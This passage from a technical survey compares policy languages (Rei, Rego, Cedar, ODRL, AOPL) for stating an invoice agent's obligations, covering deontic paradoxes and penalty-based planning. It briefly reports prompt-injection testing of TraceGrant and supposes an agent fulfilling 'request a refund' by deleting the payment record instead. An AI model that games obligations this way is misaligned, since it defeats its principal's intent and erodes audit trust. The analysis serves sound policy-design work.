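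R3 doesn't fit the pattern, because a provision creates an obligation when the agent acts, whereas the duty to pay an invoice begins when the finance officer approves it. While the agent is idle, AgenticRei has no action to evaluate. Kagal's original notation can state the duty as a free-standing obligation with approval as its condition. Ponder would suit R3 even better, since any event the system reports, including an approval, can trigger a Ponder obligation.

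### Issuing and discharging an obligation

Joshi and colleagues distinguish between issuing an obligation and discharging it. Issuing is deterministic. When a permission with a provision applies, AgenticRei registers the obligation before it returns the tool's result, and the model can't prevent this. Discharge depends on the agent's later behaviour, because a component that can only allow or block actions can't make the agent send a message. AgenticRei tracks deadlines and audits the record afterwards. Joshi and colleagues point out that organisations and legal systems handle obligations in the same way.

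Joshi and colleagues' prototype loads policies, intercepts an action, evaluates it and returns a verdict with any obligations. On a single machine, each decision took under 10 milliseconds, including the lookup of obligations. The query took less than one millisecond, and the rest was communication between components. The prototype simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer with a trusted list, without verifying signatures, and Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to production agent systems. They support their claims about expressiveness with five example policies. They did not measure whether agents carry out their obligations, so a company couldn't use these results to predict how many of forty notifications the invoice agent would send.

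The design could lower that number because the obligation reaches the agent as text in a tool result, where attackers also place prompt injections. An agent that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results might ignore a genuine obligation.

An audit also needs evidence that each obligation was discharged. Joshi and colleagues propose, as future work, that the recipient issue a signed digital credential confirming that the notification arrived. AgenticRei could store the credential with the obligation, and an auditor could then list every obligation issued in a month with its deadline and proof of discharge.

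Without such evidence, even an accurate record can leave it unclear whether the agent complied. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 450 pairs of agent runs. Both runs in a pair were subject to the same duty, and in 398 pairs human annotators judged that one run had fulfilled it and the other had violated it. The researchers then removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether a message had arrived or whether a repair had lasted until the deadline. In 328 of the 398 pairs (82%), this left two identical records, so no judge could have told the runs apart. Restoring the evidence made 321 of those 328 pairs distinguishable.

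For R4, one confirmed notification within the hour proves compliance. Proving a breach is harder because an auditor has to know that the record covers every channel the agent could have used during that hour. Yu and colleagues return "undetermined" when the record contains too little information for either conclusion. AgenticRei is well placed to rule out unrecorded messages if everything the agent sends passes through it. However, its audit record stores the names of attributes without their values, so the record alone may not show which payment a message concerned.

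*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards verifying that an agent has met the obligations that come from the user's own request. If a user asks an agent to find a project's owner and send that person a report, TraceGrant turns the request into a contract that includes sending the report as an obligation. A ledger tracks the task's progress, and each action that changes something outside the agent must match an outstanding obligation. After a tool runs, TraceGrant compares the actual call and its result with what it authorised. It accepts the agent's claim to have finished only once every required obligation is verified.

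Liao and colleagues tested TraceGrant against prompt injection. No attack succeeded in 949 cases from AgentDojo or 400 from ASB, and the agents still completed the user's task in 77% of the AgentDojo cases and 83% of the ASB cases. When an agent fails at the task, TraceGrant's final check can reject a false report of success, but it can't supply the missing step.

### Can Rego and Cedar express these policies?

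Joshi and colleagues call obligations, rule priorities, reasoning over classes and policy-based trust in credentials "structurally inexpressible" in engines that only allow or deny. They count Rego and Cedar among these engines. For Rego this is too strong, since Open Policy Agent lets a policy return any structured data. The payments policy takes only a few lines:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
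  input.action == "pay"
  "treasury" in input.credential_issuers
}

duties contains duty if {
  allow
  not input.party_exempt
  duty := {"do": "file_report", "to": "FinCEN", "within_days": 15}
}
```

This policy allows and refuses the same payments as the Rei version. The duty arises only if the payment is allowed, and it is waived if the other party is exempt, so the rule covers both the provision and the dispensation. The policy names the trusted issuer, as Joshi and colleagues require. The deadline is part of the data, so a program can read it.

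Cedar can only permit or forbid, but its response also lists the policies that determined the decision. A policy author could write one `permit` policy for approved payments to exempt parties and another for approved payments to everyone else, and label the second with an annotation such as `@duty("file_report")`. The enforcement point would look up the annotation whenever the labelled policy appeared in the response. This works for one dispensation, but a policy with many would become hard to read.

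The claim about classes fails for the example that Joshi and colleagues give. They describe a rule that forbids agents to read protected health information and automatically covers every subclass, such as treatment plans or genetic test results. In Rego or Cedar, they argue, the author would have to list each type or maintain a separate list. Cedar can do it in one line:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource in Category::"PHI");
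```

Cedar's `in` operator matches anything below the named category in the hierarchy, at any depth. When the company adds a new type of health record, it places the type under the right category and doesn't have to change the policy. The application has to supply the hierarchy with the request, but AgenticRei also needs someone to declare the new type as a subclass. Rego can also use a hierarchy supplied as outside data. Rei's underlying language, OWL, has an advantage when membership in a class depends on a description. KAoS, for instance, can define a class of encrypted messages from professors to students and infer that a particular message belongs to it. Cedar would need another program to classify the message first.

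Rei's advantage is less clear with rule priorities. In Cedar, a `forbid` always overrides a `permit`, so an exception has to go inside the prohibition, as R2's approval does. This gives the right decision, but whoever adds the exception has to edit the original rule. In Rei, a compliance department can leave a company-wide prohibition unchanged and add a permission that takes priority over it. A Rego author could get the same effect by storing priorities as data and writing a rule that uses them to decide which policy applies.

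Rego and Cedar lack a built-in life cycle for obligations. After Rego returns a duty, it doesn't store the duty, match later actions to it or detect that the deadline has passed. The company would have to build a program to do this. AgenticRei's obligation manager does it, but the manager is separate from the Rei rules and could probably take its duties from Rego's output just as well.

Rei's more distinctive benefit is that its terms have fixed meanings. One Rego author chose the name `duties`, but another might call the same thing `notify`. In Rei, a dispensation written by one author can cancel an obligation written by another, and Kagal's first engine could already answer queries for all of an agent's current obligations. Fixed meanings would also let a program check a policy for mistakes before anyone used it, such as obligations that the agent has no permission to carry out. Joshi and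 colleagues acknowledge that Rei has no such analysis yet. This check would have found that their payments policy was missing a permission to file reports.

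## ODRL: obligations checked against a record of events

Researchers have already defined a check for obligations that an agent lacks permission to carry out in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). ODRL is a language for terms of use from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body. It began as a way to manage rights in digital content such as music and e-books. Organisations now also use it for privacy policies and for data they share with one another.

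W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines a policy as a group of rules, each of which is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. A rule connects an action, such as printing or deleting, with an asset, the thing the action applies to. It can also name the people, organisations or agents that issue the rule or have to follow it, which are called parties. A constraint limits when the rule applies, for instance to dates before 2027. A refinement narrows the action, asset or party, such as limiting printing to at most 1,200 dots per inch.

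### Obligation, duty, remedy and consequence

ODRL uses duties in four ways:

| Name | Attached to | When the party must act | W3C's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The policy itself | In any case | Delete a document |
| Duty | A permission | Before using the permission | Pay 5 euros before playing a song |
| Remedy | A prohibition | After breaking the prohibition | Anonymise data after indexing it |
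| Consequence | An obligation or a permission's duty | After failing to fulfil it | Pay 10 euros to a charity and still delete the document |

R3, the requirement to pay each approved invoice within 30 days, is an obligation in this sense. R4, which requires a notification within an hour after a payment, is harder to classify. In AgenticRei, using a permission creates an obligation to do something afterwards, but ODRL's duties come before the permitted action, so a duty can't express R4. *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)* (Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, 2025) gives the example of a rule that lets someone collect personal data but requires them to delete it within a month, which a duty can't express either.

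As Bonatti and colleagues read the standard, a party that fulfils a duty once may use the permission any number of times. This suits a website that asks its users to register, but not one that charges for every view. If the company made the finance officer's approval a duty attached to a general permission to pay, one approval could cover every later payment.

A remedy suits R7, the contrary-to-duty obligation to report a double payment and request a refund. The company would prohibit the agent from paying an invoice it has already paid, and attach the report and the refund request as remedies. But ODRL doesn't let a remedy or a consequence have a consequence of its own, so the company can't add a rule for an agent that pays twice and then fails to request the refund.

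### When a record violates a policy

The W3C standard explains all this in English. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) gives ODRL a mathematical meaning by treating policies as queries on a database. The database holds the "state of the world", a set ω of events. Each event e lists a time, an action and other features such as the actor and the asset. A rule τ is a list of conditions on those features, and match(τ, e) is true if e meets all of them.

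In the basic version of the language, a policy consists of permissions P, prohibitions F and obligations O. The record ω violates the policy if at least one of these statements is true:

```
(1)  ∃e ∈ ω   ∀τ ∈ P    ¬match(τ, e)
(2)  ∃e ∈ ω   ∃τ ∈ F     match(τ, e)
(3)  ∃τ ∈ O   ∀e ∈ ω    ¬match(τ, e)
```

In words, the record contains an event that no permission covers or an event that a prohibition covers, or there is an obligation that no event fulfils.

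The first two statements are true if the record contains an event that should not be there, and the third is true if a required event is missing. An agent that does nothing all month leaves an empty record, so (1) and (2) are false. But if the policy contains any obligation, (3) is true and the agent has violated the policy.

The definition assumes that anything absent from the record did not happen. If the payment system fails to log a payment, the agent appears to have broken its obligation. Yu and colleagues' method could instead return "undetermined" for an incomplete record.

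Salas and colleagues illustrate the definition with three events:

| Time | Actor | Action | Asset | Resolution | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Print | Picture | 500 dpi | |
| 2 | Bob | Read | Book | | 450 |
| 3 | Alice | Print | Book | 600 dpi | 300 |

Their policy has one rule of each kind. Alice may print the picture. Bob must not read the book between times 3 and 5 if it has more than 250 pages. Bob must read the book before time 3.

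Bob reads the book at time 2, which fulfils his obligation and is too early to break the prohibition. But the only permission in the policy is for Alice to print the picture, so Bob's reading and Alice's printing of the book each make statement (1) true. The record therefore violates the policy, and one of the violations is Bob's reading, which the policy required.

No record of events can satisfy this policy, because Bob must either read the book without permission or leave his obligation unfulfilled. Standard deontic logic rules out such a case through its principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The basic version of ODRL does not include this principle, so a policy's author can break it by forgetting a permission, as happened with the report to FinCEN in AgenticRei's payments policy.

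Full ODRL restores part of the principle. The standard says that a party with a duty "MUST have the ability to exercise the Duty Action", and it defines a permission as the ability to exercise an action. Salas and colleagues therefore require every permission's duty, every remedy and every consequence to appear among the policy's permissions. They don't require this of free-standing obligations like Bob's, which come under a separate consistency test. Bob's policy fails that test, which a policy passes only if every event that would fulfil an obligation also matches a permission and no prohibition overlaps with either.

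They also suggest repairing an inconsistent policy by removing any part of an obligation that nobody has permitted. In Bob's case, this removes the whole obligation. If a program then deletes the empty rule, everybody satisfies the previously unsatisfiable policy by doing nothing. Adding the missing permission is probably closer to what the policy's author wanted.

Bonatti and colleagues instead count any action that fulfils an obligation as compliant with the policy that imposed it, so Bob may read the book without a separate permission. They call this a temporary solution because a second policy may govern the same action. For example, a music seller can require a payment that the buyer's bank forbids. Salas and colleagues object that if several events could each fulfil the same obligation, it is unclear whether all of them become permitted. For the invoice agent, the rule would not settle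 whether an obligation to pay an invoice also permits paying it a second time.

### Paying an invoice within 30 days

Suppose the finance officer approves invoices 1187 and 1188 on 1 December, which is day 0. For invoice 1188, the company could write R3 in ODRL like this, with shortened names and an action `pay` from a vocabulary of its own:

```
"obligation": [{
  "assignee": "invoice-agent",
  "action": "pay",
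  "target": "invoice-1188",
  "constraint": [{
    "leftOperand": "dateTime",
    "operator": "lteq",
    "rightOperand": "2026-12-31"
  }]
}]
```

In Salas and colleagues' notation, the obligation is a rule with four conditions:

```
Actor = invoice-agent  ∧  Action = Pay  ∧  Asset = 1188  ∧  Datetime ≤ 30
```

The policy also needs permissions for the agent to pay and for the officer to approve, because statement (1) applies to every event in the record. The agent pays the first invoice on time and the second one a day late:

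| Day | Actor | Action | Asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finance officer | Approve | 1187 |
| 0 | Finance officer | Approve | 1188 |
| 28 | Invoice agent | Pay | 1187 |
| 31 | Invoice agent | Pay | 1188 |

An auditor who evaluates the record at the end of day 10, day 29 and day 31 gets these results from statement (3):

| Evaluated on | 1187, with deadline | 1188, with deadline | 1188, without deadline |
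|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Day 29 | Fulfilled | Violated | Violated |
| Day 31 | Fulfilled | Violated | Fulfilled |

Without a deadline, an obligation counts as violated from the start until the agent pays, and as fulfilled after that, even if the payment is late. Adding the deadline corrects the result for day 31, because the late payment no longer matches the rule. On day 10, the obligation still counts as violated, although the agent has 20 days left to pay both invoices. This is because the condition on `Datetime` only determines which payments count, and nothing in statement (3) compares the deadline with the current day.

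Adding the current day would fix this:

```
(3′)  ∃τ ∈ O   now > deadline(τ)  ∧  ∀e ∈ ω  ¬match(τ, e)
```

With this change, neither invoice is in violation on day 10 or day 29, and invoice 1188 is in violation on day 31.

Suppose the company adds a consequence that requires the agent to explain any late payment to the finance officer. Salas and colleagues move an obligation with a consequence out of O, because under statement (3) the record would otherwise count as a violation whatever the agent did later. The record now complies if it contains a payment by day 30, or a late payment and an explanation sent on or after day 30. If the agent pays late and explains the delay on day 32, the record complies from that day on. But the formula doesn't refer to the current day, so the record still counts as a violation on day 10.

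The premature verdicts become a practical problem if a decision point relies on them. According to Salas and colleagues, an evaluator can decide a request by predicting the record that would result and checking whether it violates the policy. On day 10, the agent asks to pay invoice 1187. The resulting record would still contain no payment for 1188, so the evaluator refuses. It also refuses a request to pay 1188, because 1187 would still be unpaid, so the agent can never pay either invoice. Bonatti and colleagues' definition of a correct access decision leads to the same deadlock. Statement (3′) would remove the deadlock on day 10, but one missed deadline would bring it back, because every later record would contain the violation. A workable evaluator would have to check whether the request *adds* a violation.

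W3C's draft *ODRL Formal Semantics* avoids the deadlock by deciding requests from permissions and their duties alone. It also has a third status, "not-set", for an obligation that is in force but not yet performed. This describes day 10 better, but the treatment of deadlines remains unsettled. In *Introduction to the formal semantics of ODRL policies* (2026), Fornara, who leads W3C's work on the semantics, defines an obligation as active only if the action under evaluation satisfies its constraints. A compliant record must fulfil every active obligation. If the deadline is a constraint, as in the code above, an agent that makes a request on day 10 with the invoice unpaid is out of compliance. By day 31 the obligation is no longer active, so the agent is back in compliance without having paid. Fornara lists the missing notion of a deadline among the language's open problems.

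R3 also applies to *each* approved invoice, which is difficult to state in ODRL. Statement (3) requires only one matching event, so a single obligation to pay "an approved invoice" would be fulfilled by one payment, and the other thirty-nine suppliers could go unpaid. Under Bonatti and colleagues' definition, an obligation that targets a collection requires a single action on everything in it, so the agent would have to pay all forty invoices at once. The company therefore needs a program that writes a new obligation, with its own date, whenever the officer approves an invoice. The same program could handle R4 by writing an obligation to notify the treasurer after each large payment. ODRL can state these individual obligations, but the general rule that produces them stays in the program.

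A similar ambiguity affects obligations with several assignees. Bonatti and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify whether the assignees must act together, any one may act for all, or each must act separately. If a company assigns two copies of its agent to pay an invoice, the last reading would require the company to pay twice.

### Stating a purpose

ODRL has a standard term, `purpose`, for use in constraints. Bonatti and colleagues treat it as a property of an action, with values such as education or marketing. R5 could then be a permission to use suppliers' bank details with the constraint that the purpose equals `paySupplier`.

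The evaluator only compares this label with the one on the event or request. In W3C's draft, the purpose is part of the context that accompanies a request, so either the agent or a component that observes it must supply the value. If the agent labels its own requests, it can write `paySupplier`, send the bank details to someone other than the supplier, and still be judged compliant. Fornara assumes that the evaluator can determine whether each constraint holds, and leaves the connection between the policy's terms and the facts to be defined separately. That connection is easy to make for a date, but it is most of the difficulty in checking a purpose.

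A missing label can also keep a prohibition from applying. Salas and colleagues count every condition on a missing feature as false, including "is not equal to". If R5 is written as a permission that requires the right purpose, an event without a purpose doesn't match it and counts as a violation. If R5 is written as a prohibition on every purpose other than `paySupplier`, the same event doesn't match the prohibition, and a general permission to use the data would allow it. Cedar has the same weakness when a `forbid` policy refers to a missing attribute.

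### From implied permissions to policy comparison

*A Formal Foundation for ODRL*, by Pucella and Weissman (2006), gave the language its first formal semantics. It translated part of an early version of ODRL into first-order logic to determine when a set of statements implies that someone may or may not do something. In their version, paying for a film was a requirement for permission to watch it. A person who never watched the film owed nothing, so the language could not express that an idle user had failed to do something.

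Pucella and Weissman showed that even this narrower question is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can answer it quickly in every case. They could answer it in polynomial time after removing one construct that the standard hadn't clearly defined. They also found statements that two parties could reasonably read differently. For example, the standard didn't settle whether Alice or Bob chooses the printer when Alice agrees that Bob may use Printer One or may use Printer Two.

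The recent work can compare whole policies, including their obligations. Salas and colleagues call policy p contained in policy p′ if every record that satisfies p also satisfies p′. This test is useful when one organisation wants another's data. The provider publishes its terms, the requester describes its intended use as a second policy, and the two conflict if the requester's policy is not contained in the provider's.

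Suppose the company lets an accounting firm's agent read its supplier records but requires the agent to delete its copies by day 60. If the firm's policy includes the same permission and requires deletion by day 30, the two policies don't conflict, because deleting the copies by day 30 also meets the company's deadline. If the firm's policy doesn't require deletion, the policies conflict even though the firm is asking for no extra access. Progent's comparison of policies would miss this conflict because it covers only which calls a policy allows.

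Salas and colleagues prove that, for consistent policies in the basic language, a program can decide whether the requester's policy is contained in the provider's by checking only whether the provider's permissions cover the requester's and whether each of the provider's obligations has a counterpart in the requester's policy that is at least as strict. The restriction matters because no record satisfies an inconsistent policy like Bob's, so by definition it is contained in every other policy. A European project on data marketplaces uses their implementation in negotiations.

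Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis (2026), in *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation*, simplify policy comparison by splitting rules into pieces that don't overlap. For example, if a policy permits paying any amount but prohibits paying more than 5,000 euros, their method splits the permission into payments below, at and above 5,000 euros, then deletes the last piece along with the prohibition. The resulting policy contains only permissions, and a program can compare two such policies by looking for identical pieces. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. In the worst case, comparing an unrestricted rule with one that mentions three values for each of four attributes produces 7⁴ = 2,401 pieces.

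Obligations can't be split in this way. An event needs to match only one permission, so several narrow permissions can replace a broad one, but a record has to fulfil every obligation. Splitting an obligation to pay more than 10 euros at the value 20 would turn one required payment into three: one between 10 and 20 euros, one of exactly 20, and one of more than 20.

Papers in this literature define "conflict" differently. In *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (2026), two policies conflict only if there is no request that both would permit. A request for payments of up to 6,000 euros conflicts with a 5,000-euro limit in Salas and colleagues' sense because it exceeds the limit, but not in the narrower sense, because both policies allow a payment of 4,000 euros.

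### The official semantics

In May 2026, Fornara noted that ODRL 2.2 still had no official formal semantics. W3C's draft describes the evaluator's behaviour in ordinary language and worked examples, and its section on the evaluator's report contains only the words "Pending to be written". Minutes from January (W3C, 2026) list the work as "In Progress" and mention a roadmap towards a new standard, ODRL3, with a plan to support a working group before a W3C meeting in October. At a W3C workshop in London in July, Iannella (2026) still called the original information model "sound and robust" in *A future path for ODRL*.

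Until W3C settles the semantics, two evaluators can follow the published standard and give different results for the same record. If an invoice is due on day 30, an evaluator using Salas and colleagues' definition reports a violation on day 10, while one following the W3C draft reports "not-set". A company that writes its agent's obligations in ODRL therefore has to specify which semantics its evaluator uses.

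## What to do after a rule is broken: Chisholm's example and AOPL

ODRL can express R7, the requirement to report a double payment and request a refund, as a remedy attached to a prohibition. Standard deontic logic has more trouble with duties like this, which apply only after somebody has broken another rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm demonstrated the problem in 1963 with four sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in roughly this form:

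1. It ought to be that Jones goes to assist his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

The situation is ordinary. If Jones stays at home, announcing a visit would only stop his neighbours from looking for help elsewhere. The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

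### Deriving the contradiction

Let g mean that Jones goes and t that he tells his neighbours. The most direct translation into standard deontic logic leads to a contradiction in ten lines:

```
 1.  O g                         sentence 1
 2.  O (g → t)                   sentence 2
 3.  ¬g → O ¬t                   sentence 3
 4.  ¬g                          sentence 4
 5.  O (g → t) → (O g → O t)     axiom
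 6.  O g → O t                   from 2 and 5
 7.  O t                         from 1 and 6
 8.  O ¬t                        from 3 and 4
 9.  O t → ¬O ¬t                 axiom: obligations don't conflict
10.  ¬O ¬t                       from 7 and 9
```

Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other, although the four English sentences do not.

The translation applies the operator O to the whole conditional in line 2 but only to the second half in line 3. Treating the two lines alike removes the contradiction, but then one line follows from another. Suppose line 3 becomes O (¬g → ¬t). In propositional logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is true in all of them, and the new line 3 follows from line 1. O (¬g → t) follows by the same reasoning, so the new line 3 gives Jones no guidance if he stays at home.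 If line 2 becomes g → O t instead, it follows from line 4, and so does g → O ¬t.

Another option is to give up the axiom in line 9. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* argues against this with a similar example, in which you promise to help a friend on Friday and ought to apologise on Saturday if you don't. Without the axiom, you still have an obligation to apologise and an obligation not to, and the rest of the logic then makes everything obligatory. It also follows that you ought to keep your promise *and* apologise for breaking it, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity.

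R7 has the same structure. The agent ought to pay each invoice once, and if it does, it ought not to request a refund. If it pays twice, it ought to request a refund. Once it has paid twice, standard deontic logic implies both that it ought to request a refund and that it ought not to request one.

### Ranking situations from better to worse

In standard deontic logic every situation with a double payment is unacceptable, so the logic can't distinguish an agent that recovers the money from one that doesn't. The usual repair is to rank the situations:

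| Rank | Payments on the invoice | Refund requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | One | No |
| 2 | Two | Yes |
| 3 | One | Yes |
| 4 (worst) | Two | No |

A conditional obligation, written O(q | p), is true if q holds in all the best situations in which p holds. Parent, in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, surveys the logics that use this definition. An unconditional obligation depends on the best situations overall. With d for a double payment and r for a refund request, the table gives three obligations:

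```
O ¬d          the best situation overall has one payment
O(¬r | ¬d)    the best situation with one payment has no refund request
O(r | d)      the best situation with two payments has a refund request
```

The three are consistent with one another and with d, the fact that the agent has paid twice. Swapping the two middle rows would make no difference.

The cost is that d and O(r | d) no longer imply O r. The agent has paid twice, and the best situation with two payments includes a refund request, but the best situation overall still doesn't. The logic therefore contains the correct conditional obligation without ever giving the agent an unconditional one to act on. Defenders of this approach often add a restricted rule:

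□p ∧ O(q | p) → O q

Here □p means that p is settled, that is, it can no longer be changed. If the agent has queued a second payment but can still cancel it, the double payment isn't settled, and the agent is still obligated to avoid it. Once the money has left the account, the agent is obligated to request a refund.

Other logicians allow the step from d to O r whether or not d is settled, and reject the reasoning that leads to line 7. Forrester's 1984 example makes this hard to accept. In the example, if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently, and he is going to kill her for an inheritance. On this view, it follows that he ought to kill her gently, even though he can still choose not to kill her.

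Carmo and Jones avoid the choice by using two operators, one for ideal and one for actual obligations. The invoice agent ideally ought to pay once and request no refund, but actually ought to request one. This records the breach and still gives the agent something to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. A paper co-authored by Thomason, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, says Chisholm's example has no definitive solution because it raises several separate problems, each needing its own answer.

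Ross's paradox, from 1941, concerns a different inference. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, because mailing the letter makes "mailed or burned" true. Burning the letter would fulfil the implied obligation. Some logicians accept the inference and say it sounds wrong only because nobody who knew the stronger obligation would mention the weaker one. Others reject the rule behind it. This matters in practice if an agent treats each implied obligation as a goal and looks for the easiest way to achieve it. From "request a refund" it could derive "request a refund or delete the payment record", and deleting the record may take less effort. An agent should therefore plan to fulfil the obligations its principal wrote, not weaker ones that follow from them.

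### AOPL

*Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems* (Gelfond and Lobo, 2008) defines AOPL, a policy language for agents that act in a changing environment. AOPL is used with a description of the environment's possible states and how each action changes them. An agent can use both to plan, checking whole sequences of actions against the policy before it starts.

An AOPL rule is either strict or a default, which allows exceptions and contains the word `normally`. Both types can express permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations:

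```
permitted(e)  if condition        d: normally permitted(e)  if condition
¬permitted(e) if condition        d: normally ¬permitted(e) if condition
obl(h)        if condition        d: normally obl(h)        if condition
¬obl(h)       if condition        d: normally ¬obl(h)       if condition
```

In these rules, e is an action and h is either an action or its negation, so `obl(¬e)` means the agent must refrain from e. The statement `prefer(d1, d2)` switches off default d2 whenever the condition of d1 holds, much like a rule priority in Rei.

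A program translates the policy into Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of conclusions that fit all the rules. These are called answer sets. The number of answer sets reveals some kinds of faulty policy:

| Rules that apply to an action | Result |
|---|---|
| A strict rule and a conflicting default | The strict rule decides |
| Two conflicting defaults, one preferred | The preferred default decides |
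| Two conflicting defaults, no preference | Two answer sets: the policy is ambiguous |
| Two conflicting strict rules | No answer set: the policy is inconsistent |
| No rule | The action is neither permitted nor prohibited |

The last row could help the agent follow R8's instruction to ask when unsure, because it lets the agent recognise a gap that default deny would turn into a refusal.

R7's refund requirement takes one line:

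```
r7: obl(request_refund(I)) if paid_twice(I), ¬refund_requested(I)
```

The condition refers to the current state, so the obligation exists only in states where the agent has already paid twice. Chisholm's contradiction doesn't arise, because AOPL has no counterpart to the axiom in line 5 and doesn't derive new obligations from old ones. The 24-hour deadline is harder to include because an AOPL obligation requires an action in the current state. The description of the environment would have to track the time and make the obligation apply when the deadline arrives.

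### A conflict between two rules

Gelfond and Lobo's own example concerns military orders. An officer may not command a mission that he or she authorised, but a colonel may. As strict rules, these contradict each other when a colonel has authorised a mission, so Gelfond and Lobo made both into defaults and preferred the one about colonels. Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, objects that this leaves the decision to an engineer who may know less about the subject than the policy's author. She adds a rule that an officer must command a mission if a superior orders it. If an officer below the rank of colonel authorises a mission and is then ordered to command it, he or she is obliged to do something the policy prohibits.

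The invoice agent can get into the same position through R3's deadline and R6's daily limit:

```
r3: obl(pay(I))        if approved(I), due_today(I), ¬paid(I)
r6: ¬permitted(pay(I)) if over_limit(I)
```

Suppose the agent has paid 18,000 euros today, and an approved invoice for 3,000 euros is due. Paying it would take the total to 21,000, so both rules apply, and the answer set contains `obl(pay(I))` and `¬permitted(pay(I))`. The agent breaks r6 if it pays and r3 if it doesn't. The solver reports no inconsistency, because `obl` and `permitted` are separate terms with no built-in connection.

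In standard deontic logic, "not permitted" and "obliged not to" mean the same thing. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, suggest that Gelfond and Lobo left out this equivalence to accommodate other logics, and note that an author can add it with two rules:

```
¬permitted(e) if obl(¬e)
obl(¬e)       if ¬permitted(e)
```

These rules alone wouldn't expose the conflict. The answer set would also contain `obl(¬pay(I))`, but AOPL treats this as compatible with `obl(pay(I))`, since the formal opposite of `obl(pay(I))` is `¬obl(pay(I))`. The company would also need a rule that whatever is obligatory is permitted, `permitted(e) if obl(e)`. Adding it produces both `permitted(pay(I))` and `¬permitted(pay(I))`, so the solver finds no answer set.

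Inclezan instead proposes a program that searches for such conflicts directly. The program labels every rule and links each one to its original English sentence, so it can show the policy's author which sentences conflict and under what conditions. The company could then turn r3 into a default, add the same dispensation as in Rei, and add a preference for the dispensation over r3.

### Penalties in the planner

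Sometimes every available plan breaks a rule. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, point out that the original AOPL doesn't compare how closely two courses of action comply with a policy, so it can't rank such plans. A later planner by Harders and Inclezan had a "Risky" mode that allowed breaches, but it chose the plan with the fewest steps, so driving slightly too fast counted the same as failing to stop for pedestrians.

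Tummala and Inclezan add penalties to the language. For speeding on roads with a limit below 55 mph, the penalty depends on how far the car exceeds the limit:

```
penalty(r1, 1) if excess < 10 mph
penalty(r1, 2) if 10 mph ≤ excess < 20 mph
penalty(r1, 3) if excess ≥ 20 mph
```

The rule allows speeds up to 5 mph over the limit. The planner considers sequences of actions that reach the goal and works out which rules apply at each step. It adds a penalty if the agent does something prohibited, fails to do something obligatory, or does something it is obliged not to do. An action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties. The planner also adds up how long the actions take.

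An operator chooses between two modes. In non-emergency mode, the planner minimises the total penalty and uses time only to break ties. In emergency mode, it minimises time and uses the penalty to break ties.

In one example, a self-driving car has to get from location 6 to location 10. A "Do not enter" sign blocks one route, and a school bus has stopped on the other. A stretch of road takes 5 units of time above 55 mph, 10 units between 36 and 55 mph, and 15 units at lower speeds. Stopping takes 2 units. The two modes produce these plans:

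| | Emergency | Non-emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 6, 8, 7, 9, 10 | 6, 11, 12, 14, 13, 10 |
| Speeds (mph) | 45, 85, 45, 85 | 15, 65, 15, stop, 25, 15 |
| Time | 10 + 5 + 10 + 5 = 30 | 15 + 5 + 15 + 2 + 15 + 15 = 67 |
| Penalty for speeding | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0 |
| Penalty for passing the sign | 3 | 0 |
| Total penalty | 15 | 0 |

In emergency mode, the agent deliberately breaks the rules five times to save 37 units of time, although a fully compliant plan exists. Tummala and Inclezan don't explain why the car stays at 45 mph on two of the roads. By their own figures, driving at 85 mph there would save another 10 units without increasing the penalty.

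They tested the planner in two small simulated worlds. One has nine rooms, with locked doors, fires and contaminated areas, and the other is the road network from the example, with 14 locations and 11 policy rules. In all 14 room scenarios, the new planner found plans as short as the earlier planner's, in under half a second instead of two to four seconds. In the 13 traffic scenarios, it also had to optimise the car's speed, so it took between 3.6 and 18.6 seconds, while the earlier planner took less than two. A revised version took six seconds or less.

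The traffic plans were better in other respects. In one emergency scenario, people are crossing the road at location 5. The car drives on without stopping under the earlier planner's two-step plan, but stops for them under the new one. The new plan has an extra step but takes 17 units of time instead of 20, because the car drives faster. The car approaches the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a limit of 25, so the new plan is safe only in that it follows the rule about stopping.

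These results show that the method works when somebody has described every state and action in advance. An invoice agent built on a language model doesn't normally choose its actions with a logic solver, so a company would need to add one and supply it with such a description. The planner also doesn't support expiry dates for rules, which R3 and R7 would need.

### Should breaking a rule have a price?

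Penalties are most useful when full compliance is impossible. Suppose four approved invoices, each for 6,500 euros, reach their thirtieth day together. The company sets a penalty of 3 points for a payment that exceeds the daily limit and 1 point for each day an invoice is late. Paying all four invoices incurs a penalty of 3 points, while paying three and leaving the fourth until the next day incurs 1. In non-emergency mode the planner chooses the delay, even though nobody wrote a rule for this conflict. Penalties also distinguish a payment one day late from one a month late, which a verdict of "violated" doesn't. Because the planner records each penalty with the rule that caused it, the company can see why the agent chose its plan.

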